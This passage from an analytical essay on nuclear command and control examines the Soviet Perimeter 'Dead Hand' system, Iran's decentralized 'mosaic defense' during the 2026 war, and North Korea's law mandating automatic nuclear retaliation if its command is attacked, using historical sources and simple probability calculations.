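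Most accidents would produce only some of the evidence of a nuclear attack that Perimeter requires. An earthquake shakes the ground without releasing radiation. The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 spread radiation across Europe but did not produce the flash or shock of a nuclear explosion. A false launch would also require that someone had switched the system on, that every link to the General Staff had been lost, and that the crew then made a mistake. But these events might not be independent. A conventional war would be the most likely occasion for activating Perimeter, and enemy bombing could then cut the links and shake the ground at the same time.

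Correct sensor readings could mislead the crew more seriously than false ones. A single warhead that hit Moscow by accident, or that came from a country other than the United States, would set off the sensors and might well cut the links. Every condition would then be met, but the officers would not know who had fired or whether more was coming. The American "Furtherance" instructions had a similar fault until President Johnson changed them in 1968, because they applied regardless of who was responsible. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the Perimeter crew can choose among targets or only fire everything.

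Perimeter seems less open to misuse than American predelegation. Eisenhower's commanders had everything they needed for a launch from the start. If Yarynich's description is accurate, the Soviet bunker crew received authority only after a leader had activated the system, the sensors had registered explosions and the communication links had failed. That would make it much harder for a rogue officer to launch outside a crisis. However, Yarynich described a transfer of authority, and it is not publicly known whether the equipment physically prevents the crew from firing before they receive it.

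Once launch authority had passed to the bunker crew, control would be weaker than under Eisenhower's arrangement. Eisenhower had chosen a few senior commanders, while Perimeter would leave the decision to whoever was on duty. A surviving minister might be unable to reach the bunker to stop a launch.

### Deterring an enemy who has not been told

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a buried device that could destroy all life on earth. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn did not want anyone to build it, but used it to show that a deterrent could be terrifying, cheap and almost certain to work, yet still be unacceptable because nobody could control it if deterrence failed.

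In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has such a machine. After an American general sends his bombers to attack without authority, the Soviet ambassador reveals for the first time that a nuclear strike will trigger the device. His government had planned to announce it the following Monday. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that keeping the machine secret defeats its whole purpose.

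Perimeter is less extreme than either machine, since it fires ordinary missiles and, by most accounts, needs a crew. But Moscow never told the United States about it, which is the mistake Strangelove complained of. An American planner in 1985 who thought that a strike on Moscow would paralyze Soviet forces had heard nothing official to change his mind. Blair, too, thought the Soviet command system was vulnerable. If Washington had attacked because of such a view, Perimeter would have retaliated without having deterred the attack.

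Thompson explains the secrecy by arguing that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who knew about it. If so, secrecy did little to weaken its effect, because a Soviet leader could feel free to wait whether or not the Americans had heard of Perimeter. Secrecy also protected the equipment. If American planners had learned where the bunkers and command rockets were, they could have targeted them, and a few more warheads might have removed the system's benefit.

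This explains why Perimeter could be useful in secret, but it does not show that secrecy was the better choice. The Soviet government could have announced the system's existence and kept its locations, frequencies and codes hidden, as Britain acknowledges its letters of last resort but keeps their contents secret. An announcement would have discouraged an American attack and still allowed Soviet leaders to wait. It might also have frightened the public or led the United States to build something similar, as some American analysts later proposed to do with artificial intelligence.

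Perimeter became public only after the Cold War. Experts on the Russian military had been publishing articles about it since the early 1990s, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, but senior American and Russian officials were still reluctant to discuss it in 2009. When Thompson told James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Woolsey had been director of the CIA in 1993, the year Blair described the Dead Hand in the *New York Times*. He may have been concealing what he knew. If he was not, then published accounts of the system had not reached one of the people who most needed to know about it for it to work as a deterrent.

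### Yarynich's measure of deterrence

Yarynich later argued for more openness about command systems. In his book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003), he objected to judging deterrence by the number of weapons likely to survive an attack. His method also accounts for the ways command can fail and the full range of retaliation that might follow.

A hypothetical example shows why the spread matters. Suppose a country has 200 single-warhead missiles, each with a 20 percent chance of surviving a first strike. On average 40 survive, and about nine times in ten the number is between 31 and 49. From these figures alone, the outcome seems fairly predictable.

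Suppose the regular command system has a 40 percent chance of reaching all the surviving missiles, a 20 percent chance of reaching a quarter of them and a 40 percent chance of reaching none. Suppose also that a backup like Perimeter, if switched on, reaches the rest in 70 percent of the cases where the regular system fails to reach them all.

| Retaliation | Regular system only | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
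| No warheads | 40% | 12% |
| About 10 warheads | 20% | 6% |
| About 40 warheads | 40% | 82% |
| Average number of warheads | 18 | 33 |

With the regular system alone, retaliation averages 18 warheads, but a result near 18 is very unlikely. The attacker has a 40 percent chance of facing no retaliation and a 40 percent chance of facing about 40 warheads. The risk of 40 warheads will deter a cautious attacker, but a desperate one may attack in the hope of facing none.

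The backup raises the defender's chance of launching at least 30 warheads from about 39 percent to about 80 percent, which might persuade its leaders to wait out a doubtful warning. If they keep the backup secret, though, the attacker will consider only the regular system and see a 40 percent chance of escaping retaliation when the true figure is 12 percent.

Yarynich took part in a related study of actual American and Russian weapons, *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011). The study used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn outcomes to produce a range of results. It assumed smaller arsenals with all weapons off alert. A "First Echelon" of single-warhead missiles in silos would need hours to become ready for launch, and a "Second Echelon" of mobile, submarine-based and multiple-warhead missiles would need days or weeks.

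Blair and colleagues found that enough First Echelon missiles would survive an attack for deterrence to hold, provided the other side had a limited number of missile interceptors. The Second Echelon strengthened this result. With forces like these, a president could not launch under attack even if he wanted to, and Yarynich's aim of giving leaders time would no longer depend on a secret switch. But the country would depend completely on its command system still working hours or days after the attack, when crews had finished preparing the missiles.

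### Russian statements since 2011

Russian officers now speak about Perimeter in public. In 2011 General Sergey Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, confirmed to the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that it was operational. In 2009 Thompson had told ABC News that it was still in place but on lower alert.

General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the missile forces' main staff who appears as Esin in the 2011 study, was less confident in 2018, 33 years after Perimeter entered service. The United States was then preparing to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had removed the Pershing II missiles from Europe. Yesin warned that Perimeter might become ineffective because, after an attack with new short-warning missiles of this kind, it would have few weapons left to launch, even if the launch order was guaranteed.

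In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, taunted President Donald Trump with the system during an online quarrel, reminding him how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. On August 1 Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. He did not say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the matter down, saying that American submarines were always on duty and that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

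Medvedev invoked Perimeter publicly, as Strangelove said the owner of such a machine should, but his post gave Washington no new information about whether the system was switched on or how well it would work. If Trump meant missile submarines, he responded by moving the kind of weapon whose short flight time had originally worried Soviet planners. Neither government is known to have otherwise changed the alert level of its nuclear forces, and Peskov's answer suggests that Moscow did not take the order as preparation for an attack. In a more serious crisis, a Russian leader might see the same movement as a reason to turn Perimeter on.

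## Iran in 2026 and a force that fought on without its leader

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, that day. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the attackers used none. The war is still useful evidence about decapitation, because Iran had spent two decades preparing its forces to fight without orders from the capital.

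The first day's strikes also killed the defense minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. The Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, control Iran's ballistic missiles and had answered only to Khamenei. By March 1, Iranian media had confirmed the deaths of four more generals, including the General Staff's head of planning and operations (Institute for the Study of War, 2026). A council of President Masoud Pezeshkian, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric carried out the supreme leader's duties until March 8, when Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded his father.

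### The retaliation

Iran attacked the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, and fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the Emirates on the first day, according to the Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026). It also fired about 100 missiles at Israel that day. By the fourth day it had launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in all, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

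The launch rate then fell steeply. On March 5, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said missile launches had dropped by 90 percent in five days and drone launches by 84 percent (L'Orient Today, *Iran’s military capabilities questioned as drone and missile numbers decline*, 2026). But Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) found no apparent reduction in missile attacks on the Emirates between the third day and March 17. In late March Iran was still launching 20 to 30 ballistic missiles a day, according to analysts cited by RFE/RL. By about the end of the month it had launched 6,770 missiles and drones, according to a count in TRT World's *Iran's operational momentum persists despite US claims of capacity degradation* (2026).

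Some of this fire was well aimed. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes hits on radars, satellite communications equipment and important aircraft at American bases in five countries. Someone must have chosen these targets carefully, either before the war or while it was being fought.

Killing the leadership had worked better eight months earlier. In June 2025, Israel killed several senior Iranian commanders on the first day of a twelve-day war, and the Institute for the Study of War found that the disruption delayed Iran's first counter-strike. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) reports that later Iranian salvos in that war also became less coordinated. It attributes Iran's better response in 2026 partly to lessons from 2025 and partly to the large American military build-up before the attack, which gave Iran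 time to prepare. A surprise attack might therefore have paralysed Iran's forces more. The Soviet Perimeter system had a similar limitation, because a leader had to switch it on in time.

### Mosaic defense

The Guards call their system for fighting without central orders "mosaic defense". It grew out of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Saddam Hussein's highly centralized army collapsed in about 26 days. Mohammad Ali Jafari, then head of the Guards' strategic studies center, supervised the drafting of the doctrine in 2005, according to *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026), a study by a retired Indian air vice marshal. Jafari became commander of the Guards in 2007 and reorganized them into 31 provincial commands.

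Each command has its own headquarters, intelligence service and weapons stocks, and can call up local members of the Basij, a volunteer militia. If its commander loses contact with Tehran, he may act on instructions issued earlier. In the terms used for nuclear forces, he has both a standing order and predelegated authority. Farzin Nadimi, a defense specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, said the system was designed to help provincial forces resist an invading army. In 2026 no army invaded, but Iran used the same principle to keep firing missiles and drones at other countries.

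Iran also prepared replacements for its leaders. Six days before the attack, Israel Hayom (2026) summarized a report that Khamenei had named four layers of successors for every post he appointed personally, and had told senior officials to name up to four replacements each. He had also authorized a few trusted loyalists to make decisions if he died or lost contact. A deputy defense minister said in Reuters' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026) that each figure in the Guards' command structure had named successors three ranks down.

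Mohan found no strong public evidence that Iran had ever rehearsed the whole arrangement, with every province cut off from Tehran at once. The provinces were probably not completely cut off in 2026 either. Robert Tollast, a British defense analyst quoted in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026), said local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some communications. He suggested missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers, because an enemy could intercept radios and cell phones.

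### Lost launchers and lost command

Iran's fire may have declined either because the attackers had destroyed its launchers or because they had disrupted its command. Only the disruption of command would be an effect of decapitation.

The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the Israeli estimate of the share of Iran's launchers destroyed rose from 65 to 75 percent in two days in early March. If launchers were the only limit, fire should have fallen in the same proportion. The table compares launcher losses with changes in fire, using the 65 percent figure for the first two rows and the 75 percent figure for the last.

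| Count | Fire left, compared with the start | Launchers left | Fire per surviving launcher, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launches, American figure for March 5 | 10% | 35% | 29% |
| Missiles at Israel in the days before March 7 | 20–25% | 35% | 57–71% |
| Missiles at Israel on March 7 | about 12% | 25% | about 48% |

By any of these figures, the surviving launchers fired less often than they had at the start. The loss of launchers explains most of the fall in launches, but something else held back the surviving ones. Both attackers had an interest in reporting success, so the percentages are rough.

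Lost command is only one possible explanation for Iran's reduced missile fire. JINSA, a Washington research group, considers launchers the bottleneck and notes that each launch gives American and Israeli forces another chance to find the ones that remain. A commander with few launchers therefore has good reason to use them less. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment similarly suggested to The Express Tribune (2026) that Iran might be saving its launchers and relying more on drones. Fear may also have played a part. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) cited Israeli intelligence that some missile crews had refused to go to their launch sites.

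CSIS thought a breakdown in command might have contributed mainly to the first drop. The steady rate of fire after the third day fits that view. Commanders kept dying throughout March, so the rate should have kept falling if it had depended heavily on them.

The poor timing of Iran's attacks is better evidence of lost command than their low volume. To overwhelm Israel's air defenses, Iran needed many missiles and drones to arrive together. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Israel's public warnings indicated at least 20 separate barrages on February 28 but only four in the 24 hours to the following afternoon. These small waves seemed poorly coordinated. Provincial units could each launch the weapons they had, but they could not easily coordinate their launches without a working headquarters.

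### The strikes on Oman

On March 1, two drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman. One struck housing for foreign workers and injured one person, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks, according to The Jerusalem Post. Oman had been mediating Iran's talks with the United States, so Iran had little to gain from attacking it.

The same day, Al Jazeera asked Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about attacks on countries that had served as intermediaries. He replied, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) and other outlets carried his explanation that military units were now "independent and somehow isolated". He said they were acting on "general instructions given to them in advance".

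Araghchi presented this isolation differently in a post on X that day, boasting that mosaic defense let Iran decide "when—and how—war will end" (quoted in The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy*, 2026).

Pezeshkian gave the same explanation on March 7, when he apologized to Iran's neighbors. He said the armed forces had acted on their own initiative after losing their commanders. Tag (2026) reports that he described their authority as a kind of "fire at will", which the leadership council had now withdrawn. Yet missiles and drones were still flying toward Gulf states when he spoke. The Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) reports that a military spokesman then said Iran had attacked only countries that had provided space for American operations.

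The Middle East Forum's article dismisses the explanation as political rhetoric. It argues that confused, leaderless units would have fired sporadically, but Iran hit several countries with large salvos within hours. Iran had also threatened for months to make any war regional. The article also questions how the government could have regained control by March 7, when the Guards had lost more commanders.

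The first argument is weaker than it looks, because units that had received the same targets and timetable before the war could fire together without a new order. The opening salvo therefore shows that Iran had a plan, but not that anyone was directing it on the day. The apology is still misleading, since someone chose to include four Gulf states in the plan. Only the strike on Oman looks like a plausible mistake.

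Later events suggest that the center could restrain its forces when it wanted to. On March 18, President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's South Pars gas field if Iran attacked Qatar again. The Institute for the Study of War recorded no further attack on Qatar in the next six days, while drone launches at Bahrain rose from two a day to 36 on March 23. By then, someone could evidently tell units which country to spare. Araghchi's interview also supports this, because he said officials had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets.

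Pezeshkian lacked control, but others may have had it. In April, opposition media reported that he had criticized two top commanders for "unilaterally" escalating attacks on Gulf states. If the report is true, generals who ignored the president made the decisions, rather than isolated units in the provinces.

Iranian statements about attacks on Oman contradict one another. On March 3 the General Staff denied carrying out any strike there, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026). After drones hit fuel tanks at the Omani port of Salalah on March 11, Iran's military headquarters called the attack suspicious and blamed the United States and Israel, as Madhyamam's *Iran denies attacking Oman, blames US-Israel 'false flag'* reports. On March 28 drones damaged a crane at Salalah, and a military spokesman said Iran had targeted an American supply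 vessel well away from the port. Foreign governments had to decide how to respond without knowing whether Tehran had ordered an attack, failed to prevent it or had no part in it.

### Restraining the units and ending the war

Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile on March 4, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones to attack an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims. Either incident could have brought another country into the war, and Reuters warned that mid-ranking officers with authority to attack neighboring states could widen it by miscalculation.

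It was also unclear who could end the war. Carter had warned that killing an enemy's leaders might leave nobody able to agree to stop. Khamenei had had the final say on all important matters, but by late April Iran no longer had "a single, undisputed clerical arbiter", according to Reuters' *Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role* (2026), and commanders of the Guards dominated decisions. Ali Larijani, the security chief, might have helped hold the government together, but an attack killed him in March. *The Islamic Republic 3.0* describes him as a unifying figure with strong ties to both politicians and the Guards.

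Despite decentralization, somebody in Iran could still stop the firing, at least for a while. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire in April, but by July they were attacking each other again. On July 11 Araghchi met officials in Oman, and within a day there were reports that Iranian forces had hit targets there. Hilotin (2026), in *Iran’s chain-of-command in chaos*, asked whether the diplomacy and the attacks came from one chain of command. The Guards may have opposed the policy Araghchi was negotiating, in which case better communications would not have helped.

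In August Mojtaba Khamenei moved to strengthen central command by ordering the General Staff to complete its merger with the Khatam ol Anbia headquarters, which runs wartime operations. His father had separated the two in 2016. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) interpreted the merger as a response to lessons from both wars, meant to speed up decisions and improve coordination between the Guards and the regular army. Sharifi counted six military appointments in 48 hours in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*. Iranian leaders evidently thought autonomous units were not enough. A single headquarters can direct and restrain those units more easily, but it also gives an attacker a more valuable target.

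The new leader has stayed out of sight. The institute could not confirm that he had made the August appointments himself, and in October Bucy (2026) still treated his whereabouts and physical condition as unknown in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*. An officer who receives an order in his name has to trust the people who pass it on. Nuclear command systems use codes to reduce that problem, but a code proves only that whoever sent the order had it.

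### Applying the evidence to nuclear forces

The war supports the view that an attacker can't count on paralyzing its enemy. The United States and Israel had excellent intelligence and killed nearly everyone at the top of Iran's command, but Iran still retaliated the same day. Most of the preparation was inexpensive, since it consisted of lists of successors and instructions written in advance. The results also resemble what Carter expected of American forces in the 1980s, which was that they would retaliate, but less coherently than planned.

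A nuclear attack would disrupt communications more than the conventional bombing of Iran did. Iran still had at least some telephone lines, roads for messengers and time to repair the damage. Nuclear explosions could disable electronics across a continent and black out radio within minutes. Iranian units also had weeks to recover from early mistakes, while a country under nuclear attack might lose most of its weapons in the first hour.

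Nuclear weapons would also make it far more dangerous to delegate authority so widely. If 31 commanders each had an independent 20 percent chance of surviving and retaliating, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.9 percent (1 − 0.8^31). But if each also had an independent 1 percent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 27 percent (1 − 0.99^31). A mistaken drone strike injured one worker at Duqm, and Iran's foreign minister could try to explain it away. A nuclear warhead could have killed everyone in the port, and few governments would wait for an explanation before responding.

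Mohan points out that India and Pakistan have kept central control over their nuclear weapons. He considers this appropriate for India because it helps prevent accidental use, but warns that it leaves the country open to decapitation. Neither country could copy Iran's arrangement without also giving provincial officers warheads and any codes needed to use them.

### Why mosaic defense did not deter the attack

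Western researchers had written about mosaic defense for more than a decade, and news of Khamenei's succession plans appeared before the war. According to Mohan, the attackers reportedly planned to hit several thousand points, which suggests that they did not expect killing a few leaders to be enough. They therefore attacked despite having good reason to expect retaliation.

In the earlier comparison between striking and waiting, mosaic defense kept the chance of retaliation (p) high, but the loss from retaliation (L) was small by nuclear standards. By March 7, officials had counted at least 1,230 dead in Iran, 11 in Israel and six among American troops. Some Gulf states reported intercepting 80 to 90 percent of the missiles and drones fired at them. Iran could also do serious economic damage by hitting oil facilities and shipping, but the attackers accepted that risk.

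They also had little reason to fear a nuclear reply. An American threat assessment published in March 2026 did not indicate that Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. When Trump announced the attack, he vowed that Iran would never get one. The belief that an enemy may soon be able to inflict a much larger L can give a government a reason to strike early.

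The war is therefore better evidence about whether a country can retaliate after an attack kills its leader than about whether the prospect of retaliation deters such an attack. An attacker who accepted near-certain retaliation with conventional missiles might not accept even a small chance of nuclear retaliation. North Korea poses that risk, because it has nuclear weapons and a law on what should happen if an enemy attacks its command.

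## North Korea's law on retaliation if its command is attacked

On September 8, 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law that threatens a nuclear strike if an enemy endangers the country's nuclear command. Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, made this threat public, whereas the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret and Britain does not disclose what its prime ministers write to submarine captains. Foreign governments can read the law but cannot inspect the orders or equipment behind it.

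### The law of 2022 and the constitution of 2026

The first part of Article 3 of the law gives the president of State Affairs, Kim's main state office, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. The second creates a nuclear command organization, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from decision to launch. The third deals with an attack on the command system. Davenport (2022) notes in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that no earlier law had such a clause.

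A 2013 law allowed North Korea to use nuclear weapons only against an invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear state. The 2022 law also permits a pre-emptive strike if North Korea detects an imminent attack on its leaders or nuclear command, according to the news report *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*.

North Korea's parliament wrote nuclear policy into the constitution in September 2023 (DW, *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution*, 2023) and revised the constitution again on March 22–23, 2026. South Korea's Unification Ministry distributed the new text on May 6. North Korea published it in November (Reddy, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, 2026). The table uses the translation of both versions in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement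 the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026).

| Subject | Nuclear forces law, Article 3 (2022) | Constitution, Article 103 (2023) | Constitution, Article 89 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands nuclear forces | Kim | Kim commands "all armed forces"; no separate mention of nuclear forces | Kim, with nuclear forces named |
| Role of the command organization | Assists Kim | Not mentioned | Kim "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to it |
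| If an attack endangers the command system | A strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In May 2026 several news outlets confused North Korea's constitution with its nuclear law. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* (2026) opened by reporting that a change to the constitution now required retaliation if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim, although it traced the clause to Article 3 of the nuclear law. Fox News quoted the automatic clause as an "updated provision". Article 3 of the constitution is about citizenship, as the translation in Pyongyang Examiner's *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)* shows.

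Aris (2026), in *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*, cited South Korean intelligence for the claim that the revised constitution provides for an automatic nuclear strike. But according to Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, two lawmakers who relayed the agency's briefing mentioned Kim's authority over nuclear weapons, not an automatic strike. The automatic-strike clause was already more than three years old by then. The 2026 revision added Kim's explicit command of nuclear forces and his power to delegate their use.

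### Old practice or a response to Iran

*Quick Take*, published by 38 North, a website about North Korea, judges it highly probable that Article 89 merely publicizes existing plans for responding to war or an attack on the leadership. It also traces the delegation of launch authority to the 2022 law, which is harder to accept. Paul Bernstein and Shane Smith, two American defense researchers, analyzed that law in 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) and found nothing in it about passing launch authority to a successor. The Institute for the Study of War likewise calls the 2026 text North Korea's first mention of delegation. Kim may still have secretly delegated authority years ago, as Eisenhower did.

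The opposing view is that events abroad prompted the change. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* calls it a likely response to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 and the killing of Khamenei on February 28. The timing fits, since parliament met about three weeks after Khamenei's death. Iran had also just shown that forces with advance instructions could retaliate without their leader, which is an argument for delegation. But the 2022 clause shows that Kim's government already feared decapitation, so the events of 2026 may have affected only when it put delegation in writing.

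### A small arsenal under one ruler

Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts the country's arsenal at 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026, with enough new material for 7 to 18 more a year. An attacker can at least imagine coping with an arsenal of this size. If 5 percent of warheads survived an attack and got past missile defenses, four would hit their targets from an arsenal of 80, compared with 75 from an arsenal of 1,500.

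Suppose North Korea has 80 nuclear weapons, each with an independent 5 percent chance of surviving an attack and getting through. If all the crews receive an order to fire, an average of four warheads would land, and the chance that at least one lands is 1 − 0.95^80, or about 98 percent. Most attackers would not accept that risk, which makes the command system a tempting target. If killing Kim Jong Un reduces the chance of an order to 20 percent, the chance that at least one warhead lands also falls to about 20 percent. To achieve the same result by hunting missiles, the attacker would have to cut each weapon's chance from 5 percent to less than 0.3 percent.

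Kim could reduce this danger by sharing his authority, but each way of doing so has political drawbacks. Bernstein and Smith considered a formal line of succession, discretion for officers once Kim has ordered a strike, advance delegation of launch authority to the military, and a mixed system that would delegate authority only over short-range weapons. A named successor could become a rival, or might choose to save himself instead of retaliating. Kim has also replaced senior officers unusually often, which suggests he does not trust them. The automatic arrangement suits him because it gives nobody else the power to decide, but it leaves him as a "single point of nuclear failure".

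South Korea has announced plans that bear on this weakness. Under "Kill Chain", its forces would strike North Korean missiles before launch if a nuclear attack seemed imminent. Under "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation", they would strike the North's leaders and main military facilities. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it would rely on precise conventional missiles. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses presumes that the automatic clause is meant to deter South Korea from carrying out the punishment plan. Kim cited Kill Chain when the law passed, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use*.

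South Korea publishes these plans for much the same reason that Kim published his law, which is to convince the other side that an attack would fail or get its own leaders killed. But each government has also announced that it may strike first if it believes the other is about to. This closely resembles Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, except that both governments have declared in advance when they might strike. Jun Bong-geun, a former adviser to the South Korean government, warns in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the conflict between the two doctrines makes nuclear use by accident or misjudgment more likely.

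### What "automatically" can mean

No public evidence shows that North Korea has sensors or command rockets like Perimeter's. Lee considers the country's early-warning system weak and expects it to try to build something like Perimeter only in the long term. In *DPRK's NC3 System* (2019), Cheon cites North Korea's 2014 claim that it had automated launch systems, but found no official account of how its nuclear command system works.

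Bernstein and Smith offer a simpler interpretation, in which the clause describes a standing order and "automatically" means without a new decision. Kim would prepare an order that assigned targets to particular units, and would give it to commanders when he feared that an attack might remove him. People would still carry it out, but nobody would reconsider it. Ankit Panda raised the possibility in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that Kim might instead designate an official to order the strike.

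A standing order needs no special machinery, but Kim must issue it before he dies, and the commanders need time to find out that the condition for using it has been met. They may also need time to assemble the weapons. Bernstein and Smith think the North might store warheads and missiles separately, under different chains of command, to prevent unauthorized use. If so, units could strike immediately only if Kim had already ordered them to bring the two together. Jun, however, points out that the law requires nuclear forces to be ready to launch on order "in any conditions and circumstances", so some units may keep their warheads close at hand, at a greater risk of accident or misuse.

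The clause may also be meant to settle whether officers would choose to retaliate once Kim was dead. South Korea has promised an "overwhelming response" to any nuclear attack, so the officers would have a strong personal reason not to fire. Under a law that calls for immediate retaliation, the decision is not theirs. But the law cannot force them to obey, and Kim could no longer punish them.

Article 89 offers a second route, which is for Kim to delegate to the command organization. It sets no conditions for delegation and does not limit the organization to retaliation. Kim would still have to delegate before an attack killed him, probably early in a crisis, which Arceneaux warns against. The organization's members would also have to be somewhere else when the attack came. The Institute for the Study of War adds that mobile missile units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with central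 command. Delegation to an organization in Pyongyang would help such a unit only if the organization could reach it.

### What the drills show

Most public information about North Korea's command links comes from its state media. In March 2023, they reported a two-day drill simulating a nuclear counterattack. Before the launch on the second day, crews inspected the system for authenticating the final attack order and approving the launch, according to North Korea Leadership Watch. A 38 North analysis, reposted as Endtime's *North Korea Tactical Nuke Drill*, found that these details could not be verified from open sources but seemed within the country's capacity.

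North Korea first tested a command system called "nuclear trigger" on April 22, 2024. State media said units practiced raising their alert level and then fired four large rockets together, NK News reported. The system is supposed to let launchers switch from conventional to nuclear warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup*. A drill on May 8, 2025, was meant to check the command and mobilization of nuclear missile units, according to the association's *North Korea Conducts Nuclear Strike Drill*.

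Han infers from such exercises that North Korea has "advanced proficiency" in nuclear command and the authentication of orders. The rockets were launched, so an order can evidently reach a prepared unit when the communication links are not under attack. But Kim oversaw the 2024 and 2025 drills himself, so they cannot have fully tested what would happen without him. The radios, cables and codes that would be used to send an order after his death remain unknown, as do any reserve command posts.

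### Whether the threat has to be true

An attacker does not need to believe the clause completely in order to be deterred by it. Suppose American and South Korean planners see a 25 percent chance that Kim has a working arrangement for retaliation after his death. If he has one, they expect retaliation with a probability of 80 percent. If he does not, they still see a 10 percent chance that some officer fires anyway. Their overall estimate is

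0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275

The published threat has raised the estimated risk from 10 to 27.5 percent, although the planners think the threat is probably empty. Unlike Iran's threatened conventional retaliation, North Korea's could destroy one of the attacker's cities. In calm times, the original 10 percent would presumably have been enough to deter an attack.

In a crisis the benefit is less clear. In the earlier comparison between striking and waiting, the automatic clause raises p, the chance of retaliation, to 27.5 percent. But the same law also permits North Korea to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively, which gives its enemies a reason to raise q, the chance of being attacked anyway. If they raise it to 30 percent and the losses would be equal either way, the clause is no longer enough to make waiting the better choice.

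Bernstein and Smith are more skeptical, arguing that the clause may do little to deter decapitation if enemies doubt that the arrangement would work under the stress of war. Kim would then be under pressure to use his weapons before losing them.

That pressure could persist even if everyone else believed the bluff, because Kim would presumably know the truth. Unlike Perimeter, which was real but secret, an empty published threat might deter Washington and Seoul while leaving Kim as afraid of a surprise attack as before. He would still have a reason to fire on a doubtful warning, and with weak early-warning sensors he would probably receive many such warnings.

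### How a vague trigger could cause a launch

The law does not define an endangered command system. The system could be Kim alone, or it could include his advisers, their bunkers and the cables that carry their orders. The attack does not have to be nuclear, and it only has to put the system "in danger", so officers might have to act while Kim was still alive and able to decide. The clause also does not name anyone to judge whether the condition has been met.

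This vagueness helps to deter, because planners in Seoul cannot know how far they could go in attacking the command system without triggering a nuclear launch. It also makes an unintended launch more likely. In a conventional war, South Korean and American forces would bomb radars, headquarters and communications sites to protect their own aircraft and troops, and they might not know which of these sites also served the nuclear forces. If they hit 100 such sites, and each strike had an independent 0.5 percent chance of convincing North Korean officers that the condition for launch had been met, the chance of at least one nuclear launch would be about 39 percent (1 − 0.995^100).

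Unlike Perimeter's crew, a North Korean commander might have no evidence of a nuclear explosion, only a dead telephone line and accurate reports of bombing in Pyongyang, both of which would be normal in a conventional war. He could wait for more information, but an order to strike "immediately" discourages that, and his missiles would be in danger while he waited.

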